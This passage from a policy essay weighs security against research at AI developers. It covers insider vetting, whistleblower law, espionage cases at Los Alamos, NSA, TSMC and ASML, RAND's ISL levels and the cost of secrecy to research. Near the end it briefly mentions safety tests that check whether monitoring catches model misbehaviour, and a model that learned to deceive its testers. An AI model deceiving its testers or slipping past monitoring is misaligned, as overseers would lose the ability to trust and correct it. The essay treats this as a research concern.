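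Excluding the 1,000 citizens would be much cruder than monitoring them. Even if both thieves came from the group, the company would turn away 998 honest people to stop two. Federal law also forbids most employers from discriminating by national origin, except in jobs that legally require a security clearance.

Khawam and Schnabel argue in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) that risk-based vetting would let American developers protect national security while still recruiting the world's best researchers. Harris and Harris also want foreign researchers to remain eligible, but for a government-backed project they propose much more intrusive checks, including questions about relatives abroad and inspections of personal phones.

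A developer could ask everyone who works with model weights the same questions, regardless of nationality: whether they have another job or a stake in another company, whether anyone has offered them money for advice, and whether a government could threaten someone they love. The last question will affect foreign-born staff more often, so the company's response to a "yes" matters. If a researcher who says yes loses his job, and perhaps his visa with it, the next person under pressure will lie. A better response is to keep paying him, reduce his access for a while if necessary, and offer him legal help and a contact at the FBI. The employer then has a chance of hearing about a threat before the researcher gives in to it.

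### Whistleblowing

Monitoring can also catch someone who is trying to report danger. Suppose one researcher copies a model's alarming safety test results to send to a regulator, and another copies a training recipe for a rival. Both download unusual files late at night and send them out through an encrypted service. The software will flag both, and a company that wants to hide the test results has a reason to call the first researcher a thief too.

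Some employees suspect that companies use security as a pretext for punishing staff who speak out. A former researcher told Harris and Harris that AI developers were trying to crack down on technical staff they suspected of talking to the government. Outsiders can find it hard to tell discipline from retaliation, as in Leopold Aschenbrenner's dispute with OpenAI over his dismissal. OpenAI also used to ask departing employees to sign agreements under which they could lose their vested shares if they criticized the company. It dropped the practice in May 2024 after journalists reported it.

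The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, while no law yet regulated many of the risks that worried them. They asked companies to provide an anonymous way to reach boards, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish people who went public after other routes had failed. The last request conflicts with security, because an employee who misjudges what is dangerous to reveal can't take back a public disclosure.

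Existing laws protect some of these reports. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, an employee may reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer if her only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The act doesn't protect her if she gives the secret to a journalist or reports a danger that breaks no law.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, goes further for AI. It forbids developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the danger is legal. These employees may report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or managers. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. But the law protects only staff whose job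 is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer who discovers a danger while repairing a training run might not qualify. Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, protects workers more broadly if they reasonably believe that someone's health or safety is in danger, though they must follow rules about whom they tell.

A company can reduce the conflict by separating the people who look for thieves from the people who receive safety concerns. The security team shouldn't be able to read reports to the board or a regulator, or find out who sent them. If an alert involves someone who has recently raised a concern openly, an outside lawyer could decide whether the investigation may continue. The lawyer would need to decide quickly, since a thief could file a complaint to buy time.

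The company could also let an employee place evidence in a sealed archive controlled by an independent lawyer. She could then be sure that nobody would delete the test results, and she wouldn't need to send them to her personal account. Regulators could ask the lawyer for the files, and the security team would have less reason to mistake her for a thief. But employees would have to trust the lawyer, and a company that has already punished people for speaking up may find that nobody uses the archive.

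## The same conflict at weapons laboratories, intelligence agencies and chipmakers

Long before AI developers existed, governments and manufacturers were trying to keep secrets among experts who talked freely about their work. Some of those experts were thieves or spies, and because of trials and official inquiries, the public knows far more about what they did than about most incidents at AI companies.

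### Los Alamos in wartime

General Leslie Groves, who ran the American atomic bomb program during the Second World War, applied the need-to-know rule strictly. He thought this protected the secret and kept scientists from being distracted by one another's problems. Most of the workers at the uranium plants in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, didn't know what they were making.

Robert Oppenheimer directed Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, and believed that physicists couldn't solve the problem in separate pieces. He held a weekly colloquium where the scientific staff heard about progress and difficulties across the laboratory. Groves disliked the colloquium but let it continue, and relied instead on isolating the whole laboratory. Guards patrolled its fence, censors read the mail, and staff needed permission to discuss their work with other sites.

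Free discussion probably helped in the summer of 1944. Measurements had shown that plutonium from a reactor would start its chain reaction too early in the gun-type bomb the laboratory was designing. Within weeks Oppenheimer moved much of the staff to implosion, a method that uses explosives to squeeze the plutonium from all sides. Implosion had been a smaller project until then, but people in several groups already knew enough about it to help. Oppenheimer could also have briefed them one at a time, so it is hard to say how much the colloquium contributed.

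Strict compartmentalization could have caused a fatal accident at Oak Ridge. The physicist Richard Feynman later recalled that Army officers there knew roughly how much purified uranium a bomb needed, and thought the plant was safe because it never held that much. They didn't know that far less uranium can start a chain reaction when it is dissolved in water. A visitor from Los Alamos noticed the danger, and Oppenheimer sent Feynman to explain the physics to the plant's staff.

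Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist with British citizenship, had been spying for the Soviet Union since 1941. British security officers had cleared him, and the Americans relied on that clearance. He reached Los Alamos in August 1944 and worked on the theory of implosion. In June 1945 he gave a Soviet courier a description of the plutonium bomb, with a sketch and dimensions. Theodore Hall, who had come from Harvard at 18, separately gave the Soviets information about implosion. He said much later that he had feared an American monopoly on the bomb.

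The Soviet Union could check Fuchs's account against Hall's. Its first bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed the American design, and the historian David Holloway estimated that espionage had saved it one to two years. Fuchs confessed in 1950, and a British court sentenced him to 14 years in prison. American investigators identified Hall from decoded Soviet cables but never charged him, partly because a trial might have revealed that the cables had been decoded.

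Fuchs would have learned most of what he passed on without the colloquium, even under Groves's strictest rule, because implosion was his job. Hall also worked on implosion experiments. Compartments did more to limit a third spy, David Greenglass, an Army machinist who helped make parts for the explosives. He could describe only what he had seen in the workshop, and scientists who later examined his sketches found them crude.

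Ladish and Heim list the Manhattan Project among the failed attempts to secure a complex system. It did fail to keep its secrets from the Soviet Union, but Germany and Japan apparently learned very little, and Los Alamos tested an atomic bomb a little over two years after it opened.

### The weapons laboratories in 1999

In the 1990s, many scientists at Los Alamos and the Department of Energy's other nuclear weapons laboratories also did unclassified research with foreign colleagues. In early 1999, newspapers reported suspicions that China had obtained the design of the W88, an advanced American warhead. President Clinton asked for an inquiry. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (1999) interviewed more than 100 witnesses over 90 days and published *Science at Its Best, Security at Its Worst*.

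The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board found that the weapons laboratories generally had good guards, fences and locks, but were weak in how they handled people and information. The laboratories had periodically declared thousands of classified documents lost. Background checks could take years. Some counterintelligence officers worked part-time, and a few employees with clearances reported to foreign nationals on temporary assignment. The board also reported that between the late 1980s and the mid-1990s, the number of foreign visitors to key laboratories rose from 3,800 to 5,900 a year, while the counterintelligence budget fell almost continuously.

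It did not want to end the visits, which it considered valuable to American science. Much of its criticism concerned management. The department had had nine secretaries in 22 years, so officials who disliked a security reform could wait for its sponsor to leave, as they had done with at least two sets of proposals in the 1990s. Nextgov's *Cybersecurity holes persist at DOE labs, study finds* (1999) recounts that even after the W88 scandal, middle managers responded with a "business as usual" attitude.

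The board argued that good science and good security could coexist, because NASA and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had managed both. It called this history a "controlled experiment of a sort", which overstates how comparable the cases are. Neither agency designs nuclear weapons, so foreign spies may have put less effort into stealing from them. The board was more careful about the damage, and admitted that the evidence of what other countries had obtained was inconclusive.

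### Wen Ho Lee

The FBI's main suspect in the W88 case was Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born American citizen who worked at Los Alamos on computer codes that simulate nuclear explosions. The laboratory fired him in March 1999. Investigators never showed that he had given China anything, but they found that he had copied about 800 megabytes of codes and data from the secure network to an open one. He had then put files on portable tapes, several of which were never recovered. Lee said he had wanted backups in case he lost his files, and that he had destroyed the missing tapes.

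Keeping a private backup is an ordinary research habit, but at a weapons laboratory it was also a serious breach, because anyone who got into the open network could have reached the files. The laboratory had kept the two networks apart but had let a user carry data from one to the other, and nobody noticed for years.

A grand jury indicted Lee on 59 counts in December 1999 but did not accuse him of passing secrets to another country. He spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement. The case collapsed after an FBI agent admitted that he had given inaccurate testimony against Lee and weapons experts disagreed about how sensitive the files were. In September 2000 Lee pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling defense information, and prosecutors dropped the other 58. Judge James Parker released him and apologized for the unfair way the executive branch had held him in custody.

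A former counterintelligence chief at Los Alamos said that Lee's ethnicity had been a major reason for suspecting him. Officials denied this. The accusation resembles later complaints about the China Initiative. The case is difficult for an employer because Lee had broken an important rule. Security staff had good reason to remove his access and search for the tapes, but they could have done both without treating him as a proven spy.

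### Two missing drives and two that never existed

In May 2000, as a wildfire approached Los Alamos, staff went to secure two hard drives and found them missing from a vault. The drives held information for the emergency team that disarms nuclear devices. People with access to the vault could take them without signing for them, which was convenient for a team that might have to leave at short notice. Staff searched for more than three weeks before they told the Department of Energy. The drives turned up in June behind a photocopier, in an area that investigators had already searched, and nobody established how they got there.

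Former Senator Howard Baker and former Representative Lee Hamilton reviewed the affair for the energy secretary that September. They concluded that the Lee case, the fire and the hunt for the drives had badly damaged morale and productivity. Staff were afraid, and frightened people are slower to report a loss. That was harmful because the laboratory had its best chance of recovering the drives in the first few days.

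The government had meanwhile expanded polygraph tests, which measure signs of stress while someone answers questions. The US National Academies calculated in 2002 that if a laboratory with 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, set the test to catch eight of the spies, it would also flag 1,598 innocent people. The Department of Energy narrowed its testing program in 2006.

Controls on disks and drives became much stricter. In July 2004 an inventory at Los Alamos listed two classified disks as missing, and the director, who was also worried about a recent laser accident, stopped nearly all work. Some projects remained closed for months. Investigators concluded that the disks had never existed. Somebody had created bar codes for them but never used the codes. Estimates of the shutdown's cost ranged from about $120 million to about $370 million.

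Some Asian American academic groups called for a boycott of jobs at the laboratories over the Lee case. A later commission on science and security found that the department's policies risked undermining both its security and its research, according to a summary from the American Physical Society. The commission wanted security measures that took account of how the laboratories do science.

Congress also followed a plan that the Heritage Foundation's *Improving Security at the Department of Energy's Weapons Labs* describes, putting the laboratories under a semi-independent body, the National Nuclear Security Administration. In 2014 a panel appointed by Congress concluded that this arrangement had failed. The advisory board had partly expected this, writing in 1999 that employees' attitudes would protect secrets better than any law, regulation or management chart.

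### Edward Snowden's administrator access

The CIA knew that one of the future hijackers of September 11, 2001, had a US visa, but it didn't put him on a watchlist until weeks before the attacks. The commission that investigated the attacks criticized agencies for treating information as their own property and wanted them to share it much more widely. Intelligence analysts had a strong case for broad access, much like researchers who can't predict which colleague's result will matter.

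The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, gave many of its staff access to large internal networks. It also employed about 1,000 system administrators, many of them contractors, including Edward Snowden in Hawaii. His duties included moving documents between systems, so copying them didn't look strange. Officials later said he used simple software to collect files automatically. According to an NSA memo, a colleague typed a password at Snowden's computer, which let Snowden capture it. Snowden denied stealing passwords.

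After the soldier Chelsea Manning gave hundreds of thousands of government documents to WikiLeaks in 2010, the White House ordered agencies to improve their defenses against insiders. Reuters reported that the NSA had not yet installed its newest monitoring software at the Hawaii site where Edward Snowden worked because the network there was too slow. Snowden left Hawaii in May 2013 and gave documents on American surveillance to journalists. US prosecutors charged him with theft and espionage, and he has lived in Russia since.

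The NSA's director, Keith Alexander, soon announced a two-person rule for administrators who copy data, and a plan to replace about 90 percent of administrators with automated systems. But in a 2016 audit, the Pentagon's inspector general found that the NSA had not effectively reduced the number of people with privileged access and had left some server racks unlocked.

The reforms did not reach everyone who could take material home. In 2016, the FBI arrested another NSA contractor, Harold Martin, and found about 50 terabytes of data and piles of paper in his house and car. He had collected the material over two decades. Investigators found no proof that he had shared any of it, and a judge sentenced him to nine years in prison.

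Outsiders cannot easily judge how the tightening affected the NSA's work. Newspapers reported that skilled staff were leaving, but attributed this partly to pay and a reorganization. Snowden's motives also make it harder to draw a lesson from his case. He said he wanted to expose illegal surveillance, and a federal appeals court ruled in 2020 that one of the programs he revealed had broken the law. A control that stops administrators from copying files would have stopped him whether or not he was justified.

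### Photographs of TSMC's 2-nanometer process

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, is a better match for an AI developer because it's a private company whose value depends on thousands of pieces of technical know-how, and its rivals try to hire its engineers. *The New York Times*' "Taiwan Invokes National Security Law to Protect TSMC Trade Secrets" (2025) describes an internal system that tracks which files employees open and print. The company also watches for patent applications by former staff and has many employees sign noncompete agreements.

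According to 小丰子3C俱樂部, a Taiwanese consumer-technology site that relies on its readers' accounts, employees and visitors hand in their phones at the factory gate, use special company phones inside, and may not bring in anything that connects to a network or stores data. Some staff can apparently now use smartphones.

TSMC's customers also press for security, because its factories hold their chip designs. TSMC says that 21 of them sent it security questionnaires in 2023 and that it passed reviews by six. By February 2024, ten of its factories had received site certification from a German government agency. AI developers may face less of this pressure, because their customers probably care much more about their own data than about the developers' model weights.

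All these controls failed to stop Chen Li-ming, who left TSMC for the Taiwanese branch of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company that supplies TSMC with machines. He wanted to know exactly how TSMC made its 2-nanometer chips, then its most advanced, so that his new employer could adjust its etching equipment and win more orders. According to Domino Theory's *Former TSMC engineer gets 10 years for chip secrets theft*, he got the information in three ways:

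- In August 2023 he met a former colleague, Wu Ping-chun, in a meeting room for outsiders at TSMC's headquarters. Wu opened a file on his work laptop and let Chen photograph the screen.
- From May 2024 another employee, Chen Wei-chieh, used the password of an unsuspecting colleague to open files and sent him pictures of them. Some concerned the generation of chips after 2-nanometer.
- In May 2025 he visited a third employee, Ko Yi-ping, at home. Ko opened a file over TSMC's remote connection, and Chen photographed it.

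None of this required a phone inside the factory, because TSMC controlled cameras where it made the chips but let people read the same secrets in rooms where cameras were easy to use. Logging access to files was more effective but slow. TrendForce, relaying Taiwanese press reports, describes repeated logins from home that each lasted exactly three minutes and set off TSMC's monitoring. The company went to the authorities on July 8, 2025 (Focus Taiwan, *Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year sentence in tech leak case*, 2026), 23 months after the first photographs.

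Early reports mentioned hundreds of photos, while All About Industries' *TSMC Espionage* describes twelve pages containing the most important secrets. Both may be right. A good training recipe for an AI model is also about twelve pages long.

The court sentenced Chen Li-ming to ten years in prison, Chen Wei-chieh to six, Wu to three and Ko to two. It also convicted Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese branch, which prosecutors accused of failing to supervise Chen, and ordered it to pay NT$150 million (about $4.6 million). The Taipei Times (2026) reported in July that Taiwan's Supreme Court had rejected both men's appeals. According to ARY News' *Taiwan jails ex-TSMC engineer in trade secrets case* (2026), Tokyo Electron said it had found no evidence that the technology had reached anyone else, and the court attributed Chen's conduct to wanting to do well in his job.

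Lu Yi-yin, a colleague of Chen's at Tokyo Electron, deleted his photos. *台積電洩密案 2前工程師各判10年、6年定讞* (謝, 2026) reports that when the photos reappeared without explanation, she told the company, which told investigators. She received a suspended sentence and has appealed.

TSMC is also in a dispute with Lo Wei-jen, a senior executive who left in July 2025 after 21 years and joined Intel. TSMC says he told his exit interviewer that he was going to an academic institution. The Taipei Times (2025) relayed a report that he had asked subordinates to brief him on advanced technology and had left with more than 80 boxes of papers and books. Intel says it believes the accusations have no merit. Taiwanese prosecutors were still investigating in April 2026. Few people ask a senior executive why he needs to know something, so he can get briefings that a junior engineer would have trouble getting.

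In July 2026 prosecutors also indicted a former TSMC deputy manager for allegedly copying 21 confidential documents. *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China* (James, 2026) reports that the case came out of an investigation into a suspected spy network linked to the Chinese military.

### ASML and GlaxoSmithKline

ASML, a Dutch company, is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the smallest features on advanced chips. Employees of its California branch took software secrets to a new company, XTAL, and tried to sell a competing product. A California court awarded ASML $845 million in 2019. XTAL was already bankrupt, so ASML had little hope of collecting the money, but it took over most of XTAL's intellectual property.

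In 2023 ASML disclosed that a former employee in China had taken technical data, which the company did not consider important to its business. In July 2025 a Dutch court convicted another former employee, an engineer who had copied files from ASML and the chipmaker NXP and shared information with someone in Russia. It sentenced him to three years in prison.

ASML's supply chain partly divides up the knowledge needed to build its most advanced machine. The machine has more than 100,000 parts, and outside companies make many of them, including the mirrors, so a thief with one company's files can't build it. People who know how the parts fit together are much more useful than the files. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype with the help of former ASML engineers. The prototype produced the right kind of light but had not yet made working chips.

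Yu Xue, a senior scientist at the drug company GlaxoSmithKline's Pennsylvania laboratory, sent confidential documents on cancer drugs to partners who had founded a company in China. She pleaded guilty in 2018. A judge later found that prosecutors had not proved she intended to cause GlaxoSmithKline a financial loss. Such a loss is hard to prove because a rival with stolen research must still run years of clinical trials, and patents may prevent it from selling the drug. A drug company can therefore publish a great deal once it has filed its patents. A patent protects a training method less well, because outsiders can't easily tell whether a rival is using it.

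### Where the comparison breaks down

AI developers differ from all these organizations in their legal powers, in how quickly their secrets age and in what a thief needs besides the secret:

| Secret | Main legal protection | How long it may stay useful | What a thief still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapon design | Classification law and government clearances | Decades | Plutonium or enriched uranium |
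| Surveillance method | Classification law and government clearances | Until its targets learn of it | Often nothing |
| TSMC production process | Trade-secret and national security law | Several years | A factory and its machines |
| Drug research | Trade-secret law and patents | Years | Clinical trials and official approval |
| AI training method | Mostly trade-secret law | Weeks to years | Chips, data and engineers |
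| AI model weights | Mostly trade-secret law | Until better models are easy to get | Chips to run the model |

Developers' lack of government clearances matters less than it might seem, because Fuchs, Hall and Snowden all had official permission to see what they took. Federal law also bars most private employers from screening staff with polygraphs, but that seems a small loss given the National Academies' calculation. The government's real advantage is that it can thoroughly investigate a person's finances and foreign ties, and withdraw a clearance without proving a crime.

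Criminal law makes a larger difference to sentences. Chen Li-ming got ten years, while Linwei Ding got less than one for taking Google's files. Their offenses differed, since Chen drew in other employees over almost two years. In May 2022, Taiwan's legislature set penalties of up to 12 years for stealing its core technologies (Taipei Times, 2022), but Chen took his first photographs 15 months later. He either didn't expect to be caught or didn't think of himself as a thief. Prosecuting the company that received the secrets may deter theft better, because it gives every employer a reason to ask where a new hire's information came from.

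AI research moves too fast for some government methods to be practical. A secret could be obsolete before a year-long background check is finished. Los Alamos also had control over its staff that no company has. Its scientists lived behind a fence during a war and could not leave for a better offer nearby.

Nuclear material is the nearest counterpart to model weights in these cases, though not a close one. A laboratory can count plutonium, keep it in a few vaults and forbid anyone to be alone with it, and a developer can do much the same with weights. But a count that would reveal stolen plutonium won't reveal copied weights, so a developer has to prevent the theft.

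### What AI developers can still use

Los Alamos had the most attractive arrangement for researchers, with a firm boundary around the group and free discussion inside it. An AI developer could do this for the people who work on one training recipe, who would lose much less than if the recipe were divided among ten compartments. The group has to be small, because a spy inside it gets nearly everything. The group should also tell outsiders about hazards that affect them, as Los Alamos eventually told Oak Ridge, even when that reveals part of the secret.

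Administrators need stricter limits than researchers do. Snowden's case applies almost directly to a research cluster, because his access came from maintaining the systems rather than from a scientific role. A developer that adopts the NSA's measures should check that it has actually reduced the number of administrators, because auditors found three years later that the agency had fallen short of its plan.

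The TSMC case suggests that controls should apply wherever a secret can be viewed. A phone ban in the laboratory is of limited use if researchers can open the same file at home or in a visitors' room. A company could restrict the few documents that would reveal a whole method to phone-free rooms at the office, and let researchers read everything else remotely. It should also tell staff plainly that a former colleague is an outsider. Wu and Ko were helping someone they had worked with, and AI researchers have many friends who have changed employers.

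An inaccurate inventory can do harm. A developer that registers every copy of its weights will eventually find an entry with no file, and it should check whether the file ever existed before it stops anyone's work. It also needs employees to report a lost laptop or drive within the hour, which they are unlikely to do if they have seen a colleague fired for an honest mistake.

These cases show that a determined insider can go unnoticed for a long time, even at places with guards, clearances and decades of practice. Fuchs was at Los Alamos for about a year before he handed over the design, an insider at TSMC went unnoticed for nearly two years, and Harold Martin went unnoticed for two decades. An AI developer should assume that its own monitoring will also be slow, and limit what one person could collect in that time. The cases can't show how often any control succeeds, because nobody publishes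 a list of the spies who were deterred.

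## What stricter controls cost research

Limiting what any one insider could steal also limits what honest researchers can see. Controls up to ISL3 would leave most researchers' jobs recognizable, but ISL4 and ISL5, which are meant to defend against leading states, would substantially change their daily work.

### What ISL4 and ISL5 demand

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that the top states can each run more than 100 operations a year of the kind ISL4 is meant to stop, so a developer can become a target without being any state's first priority. ISL5 is meant to stop the handful of operations those states care about most.

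A company can choose a different level for each asset. It might protect its weights at SL4 and keep its insights at ISL2. The cost of the strict levels therefore depends heavily on how many people work with the insights they cover. Those people would have to give up a good deal:

| Level | Measure | What researchers could no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| ISL4 | Isolated networks for the most sensitive work, and no Wi-Fi in the building | Download a software library in the middle of an experiment |
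| ISL4 | No personal devices in secure areas, and searches at the exit | Photograph a whiteboard or take notes home |
| ISL4 | Remote work only from approved, fixed offices | Check a training run from home or a conference |
| ISL4 | Few or no databases and file systems shared between compartments | Browse other teams' results in a common experiment tracker |
| ISL4 | Copies of data that expire | Reopen last year's results in an old folder |
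| ISL4 | Two people present for the most sensitive insights | Test an idea alone late at night |
| ISL4 | Approval for foreign travel, and review of papers and posts | Accept a late invitation to speak, or answer a technical question online |
| ISL5 | Discussion of insights only in approved places | Think aloud over lunch |
| ISL5 | No remote work on insights at all | Live far from the office |
| ISL5 | One compartment, or a closely related set, per person | Combine ideas from several projects |
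| ISL5 | Government clearance or an equivalent check | Work in an international team |
| ISL5 | Possibly, housing on or beside the site | Keep work and private life apart |

Some of these measures hinder research in less obvious ways. ISL4 bans AI coding assistants that send data to outside vendors. An AI developer can run its own model inside the isolated network, but then it must guard another copy of the weights. ISL4 also includes "canary traps", which are slightly altered versions of a secret document that reveal who leaked it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest altering training recipes or settings. An honest researcher could waste an expensive run on a false setting, so the company would have to choose alterations that don't affect the results.

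At ISL4, people with powerful permissions must also take vacations and rotate duties, because a replacement may notice something odd. The engineer who best understands a training run could therefore be away from it at a bad moment. The security team would compare employees' travel, meetings, building entries and messages. Employees with the most sensitive access would have to report any relationship that could expose them to pressure.

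ISL5 would be hardest on people who connect different parts of a project. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the one-compartment rule particularly challenging for AI research, because researchers often need to combine insights from several areas. Researchers would rarely move to another compartment, and each move would require a formal review and sometimes a waiting period. To send data to another compartment, two people would carry it there on a drive and check it before and after the trip.

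The clearance rule might hurt research even more. Only people cleared by a single country, such as cleared "US persons", would have access, and they could not routinely share it with foreign staff. Many of the best researchers at American developers come from abroad. Google DeepMind would also have to decide which country's system applied to a team split between London and California.

The most sensitive programs would also have to run on formally verified system software, which is mathematically proven to meet its specification. AI training normally runs on Linux, which nobody has verified this way, so a company would have to rebuild many of its tools. The company also could not make exceptions to these controls in an emergency, so if a large run failed overnight and the person who could fix it lacked access, the chips would sit idle.

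Secure buildings, clearances and separate suppliers can take years to arrange, and some may require the government's help. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise companies that might need these defenses to start on the slowest ones early.

### Where RAND's experts disagreed

The experts in the 2026 RAND study argued most about measures that would hurt productivity, collaboration and company culture. Whether they stressed the need for strong security or its expense, they generally didn't dispute the other point. They disagreed about whether the protection was worth it for a particular company.

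Consulting more experts of the same kind might not settle this, because few of those consulted were AI researchers who could judge how stricter controls would affect research. The benefits of those controls are also uncertain. In RAND's 2024 study of model weights, some experts thought SL3 would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. If either view is correct, SL5 would not be worth adopting.

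### Secret patents in the Second World War

Economists have measured how government-imposed secrecy affected research. In July 1940, Congress allowed the US Patent Office to suspend a patent application and order the inventor to keep the invention secret if disclosure might harm public safety or defense. Inventors could not appeal, and after 1941 they risked two years in prison for disobeying. The office issued more than 11,000 orders, on inventions from radar to synthetic rubber, and lifted nearly all of them at the end of November 1945.

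Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, compared companies' patenting before and after the Second World War. Companies were less likely to patent in a field after the war if the patent office had made more of their wartime applications in that field secret. Having all of those applications made secret, rather than none, lowered the chance of patenting in the field by about 27 percentage points in the late 1940s and about 25 points in the late 1950s. For companies with fewer than 20 patents before the war, the drop in the late 1940s was 67 points. Gross found no clear drop for companies with wartime government research contracts.

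Gross then examined whether other inventors built on the secret inventions. Because the office lifted most of the orders at once, inventions from 1940 had stayed secret for years longer than those from 1945. He compared each secret patent's chance of being cited by any later patent with that of other patents from the same field and year. Among companies without government contracts, secret patents from 1945 did about 13 percentage points better on this comparison than those from 1940. Most of the missing citations would have come from inventions three or four years later. Gross concludes that secrecy prevented a generation of follow-on inventions but didn't permanently stop others from building on the ideas.

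The orders seem to have kept the inventions out of print, since new technical words from the secret patents became more common in books and other patents only from 1945. But this doesn't show that secrecy stopped spies, because spies don't publish what they steal. Gross also left out patents from the atomic bomb program, the best-known target of wartime espionage.

The size of these effects probably doesn't carry over to AI. A wartime inventor often couldn't sell a secret invention, while an AI developer can keep a training method secret and still sell the model. Gross also could not fully rule out that some companies kept inventing but stopped applying for patents. The fields with the most secrecy orders grew quickly both before and after the war, so the overall damage to invention may have been small.

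He found no detectable loss of citations for government contractors' secret patents. Contractors could ask permission to share an invention with suppliers and other trusted people. This suggests that secrecy does less harm when there is an approved way to share information, such as the summaries that pass between compartments at ISL3. However, contractors also had the government as a customer, which may partly explain why their citations held up.

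### Easier access to engineered mice

A study of laboratory mice provides evidence from a case where access became easier. The chemical company DuPont controlled patents on Cre-lox and Onco, two techniques for genetically engineering mice. Academics using these mice needed expensive licenses and had to report to DuPont every year. In 1998 and 1999, DuPont signed agreements with the US National Institutes of Health that replaced these requirements with a one-page form and a small fee, according to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016).

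Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2009), in *Of Mice and Academics*, linked 2,171 kinds of mice to the papers that first described them. The agreements covered 130 of these, and the rest were the comparison group. After the agreements took effect, the papers on the 130 mice received about 30 percent more citations a year than expected from the comparison group. Citations rose by 38 percent from senior scientists who had never cited the paper before and by 13 percent from those who had, though the smaller rise could have been chance. The number of new keywords, a rough measure of new research topics, rose by 26 percent, while the number of old ones did not increase.

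Easier access therefore mainly brought in new people with different questions. In the published version of the study, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016) add that inventors did not create fewer new engineered mice, as they might have if easier access had removed their incentive.

An approval queue inside a company could discourage researchers from testing unusual ideas, with less effect on ideas that are likely to work. Suppose a researcher has an odd idea that takes two days to test and has a 5 percent chance of saving 60 days of work. The test would save three days on average, so she runs it. If she first has to spend two days getting access to another team's checkpoint, the test takes four days in total, and she drops it. She would still run a test with a 50 percent chance of success, because it would save 30 days on average. The dropped experiments don't appear in the company's records,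 because nobody files a request for them.

The 30 percent figure is weak evidence about AI developers. Academics can choose their topics more freely than most company researchers, and a citation doesn't represent a fixed amount of progress. DuPont's old terms also involved money and claims on later discoveries, and a colleague's approval involves neither.

Newer studies also suggest that access to other people's work increases research output. Furman, Nagler and Watzinger (2021) found that, before the internet, local patenting rose by roughly 10% to 20% after patent libraries opened in American cities. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) found that when the First World War cut scientists off from colleagues in enemy countries, those who had relied most on foreign research produced less.

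All four studies concern sharing between organizations or countries. Secrecy between teams in one company could do less harm because managers can still coordinate the teams, or more harm because the teams depend on each other every day. No AI developer seems to have published a comparison of its research output before and after introducing compartments.

### The case against slowing down

If only one company adopts strict security, it may fall behind a less careful competitor. If two developers are equally advanced and one accepts controls that slow its research by 15 percent, it will be about three and a half months behind after two years. The leader would then be a company that cares less about theft, and possibly less about safety in general.

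Strict security can also slow research meant to make AI safe. Nobody has a theory that reliably predicts how a new model will behave, so much safety work consists of testing the most capable model available. Researchers try to make it misbehave, change its training, and see whether their monitoring catches the problem. If a test takes one day and its approval takes another, a researcher can run 10 a month instead of 20. Egress limits also make interpretability research harder.

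Limits on access to weights may hurt safety researchers more than researchers trying to make models more capable, who can test many of their ideas on small models that need less protection. Limits on sharing insights could have the opposite effect, because they mainly restrict knowledge of how to build capable models, while many safety findings can be shared freely. But a safety researcher who wants to know why a model learned to deceive its testers may need to see exactly how the company trained it.

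Compartments that reduce the number of potential thieves also reduce the number of people who can question a decision or catch a mistake. Suppose each person who knows about a training plan has a 2 percent chance of noticing a dangerous flaw and reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one person reports the flaw is over 99 percent if 300 people know about the plan, but 45 percent if only 30 do.

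Reviewers aren't independent in practice, and 30 experts may catch more mistakes than 300 people who each assume that somebody else has checked. But restricting access can still let mistakes go unnoticed. Army officers at Oak Ridge thought their uranium plant was safe because they didn't know the relevant physics.

A company can avoid some of this by restricting the recipe but not the evidence about what the model does. Most employees could then read safety test results without learning how to build the model. The company could also let a few safety reviewers see every compartment, because under a strict reading of ISL5's one-compartment rule, nobody could check how two secret methods interact.

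### What a stolen lead is worth

Supporters of strict security reply that a careful company needs a lead over its rivals to have time for testing. A company six months ahead can spend three months testing a model before release and still be first. If a rival steals the weights, the rival has the same model at once, and the company may feel it no longer has time for the tests.

The loss from stolen methods is smaller but still large. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year. Combined with the roughly threefold yearly gain from better methods, that is about a 15-fold gain each year. A rival that is a year behind in both and steals the year's methods gains a factor of three, which is worth about five months at the combined rate. The theft therefore shrinks the gap from 12 months to about seven.

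This gives a rough way to decide how much slower research is worth accepting:

months saved = (drop in the chance of theft) × (months of lead a theft would erase)

months lost = (share of research speed lost) × (length of the period in months)

Suppose strict controls would cut the chance of such a theft over two years from 50 percent to 10 percent. With five months of lead lost in a theft, the controls would save two months on average (0.4 × 5). Slowing research by about 8 percent over those 24 months would lose the same amount. The controls would therefore be well worth a 3 percent slowdown but not a 20 percent one, which would lose nearly five months.

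The chances of theft are invented, and the answer depends heavily on them. The formula also counts only the company's lead. A much larger slowdown might be justified if the stolen material could help someone build a weapon, but little would be justified if the rival would have found the methods within two months anyway. If every leading developer adopted the same controls, none would fall behind the others, though everyone would wait longer for the benefits of their research.

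People also disagree about whether the spread of AI methods is bad. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the question highly contested and take no position. Someone who thinks cheaper, better AI should be available to everyone will see the theft of an efficiency trick as mainly the company's problem, but might still want to protect a method that makes models more dangerous.

Security can be worthwhile even if it would not stop the strongest states. A government that steals a model has its own reasons to keep it from terrorists and rival governments. A company that stops everyone except two or three such governments still greatly reduces the number of people who could misuse its work.

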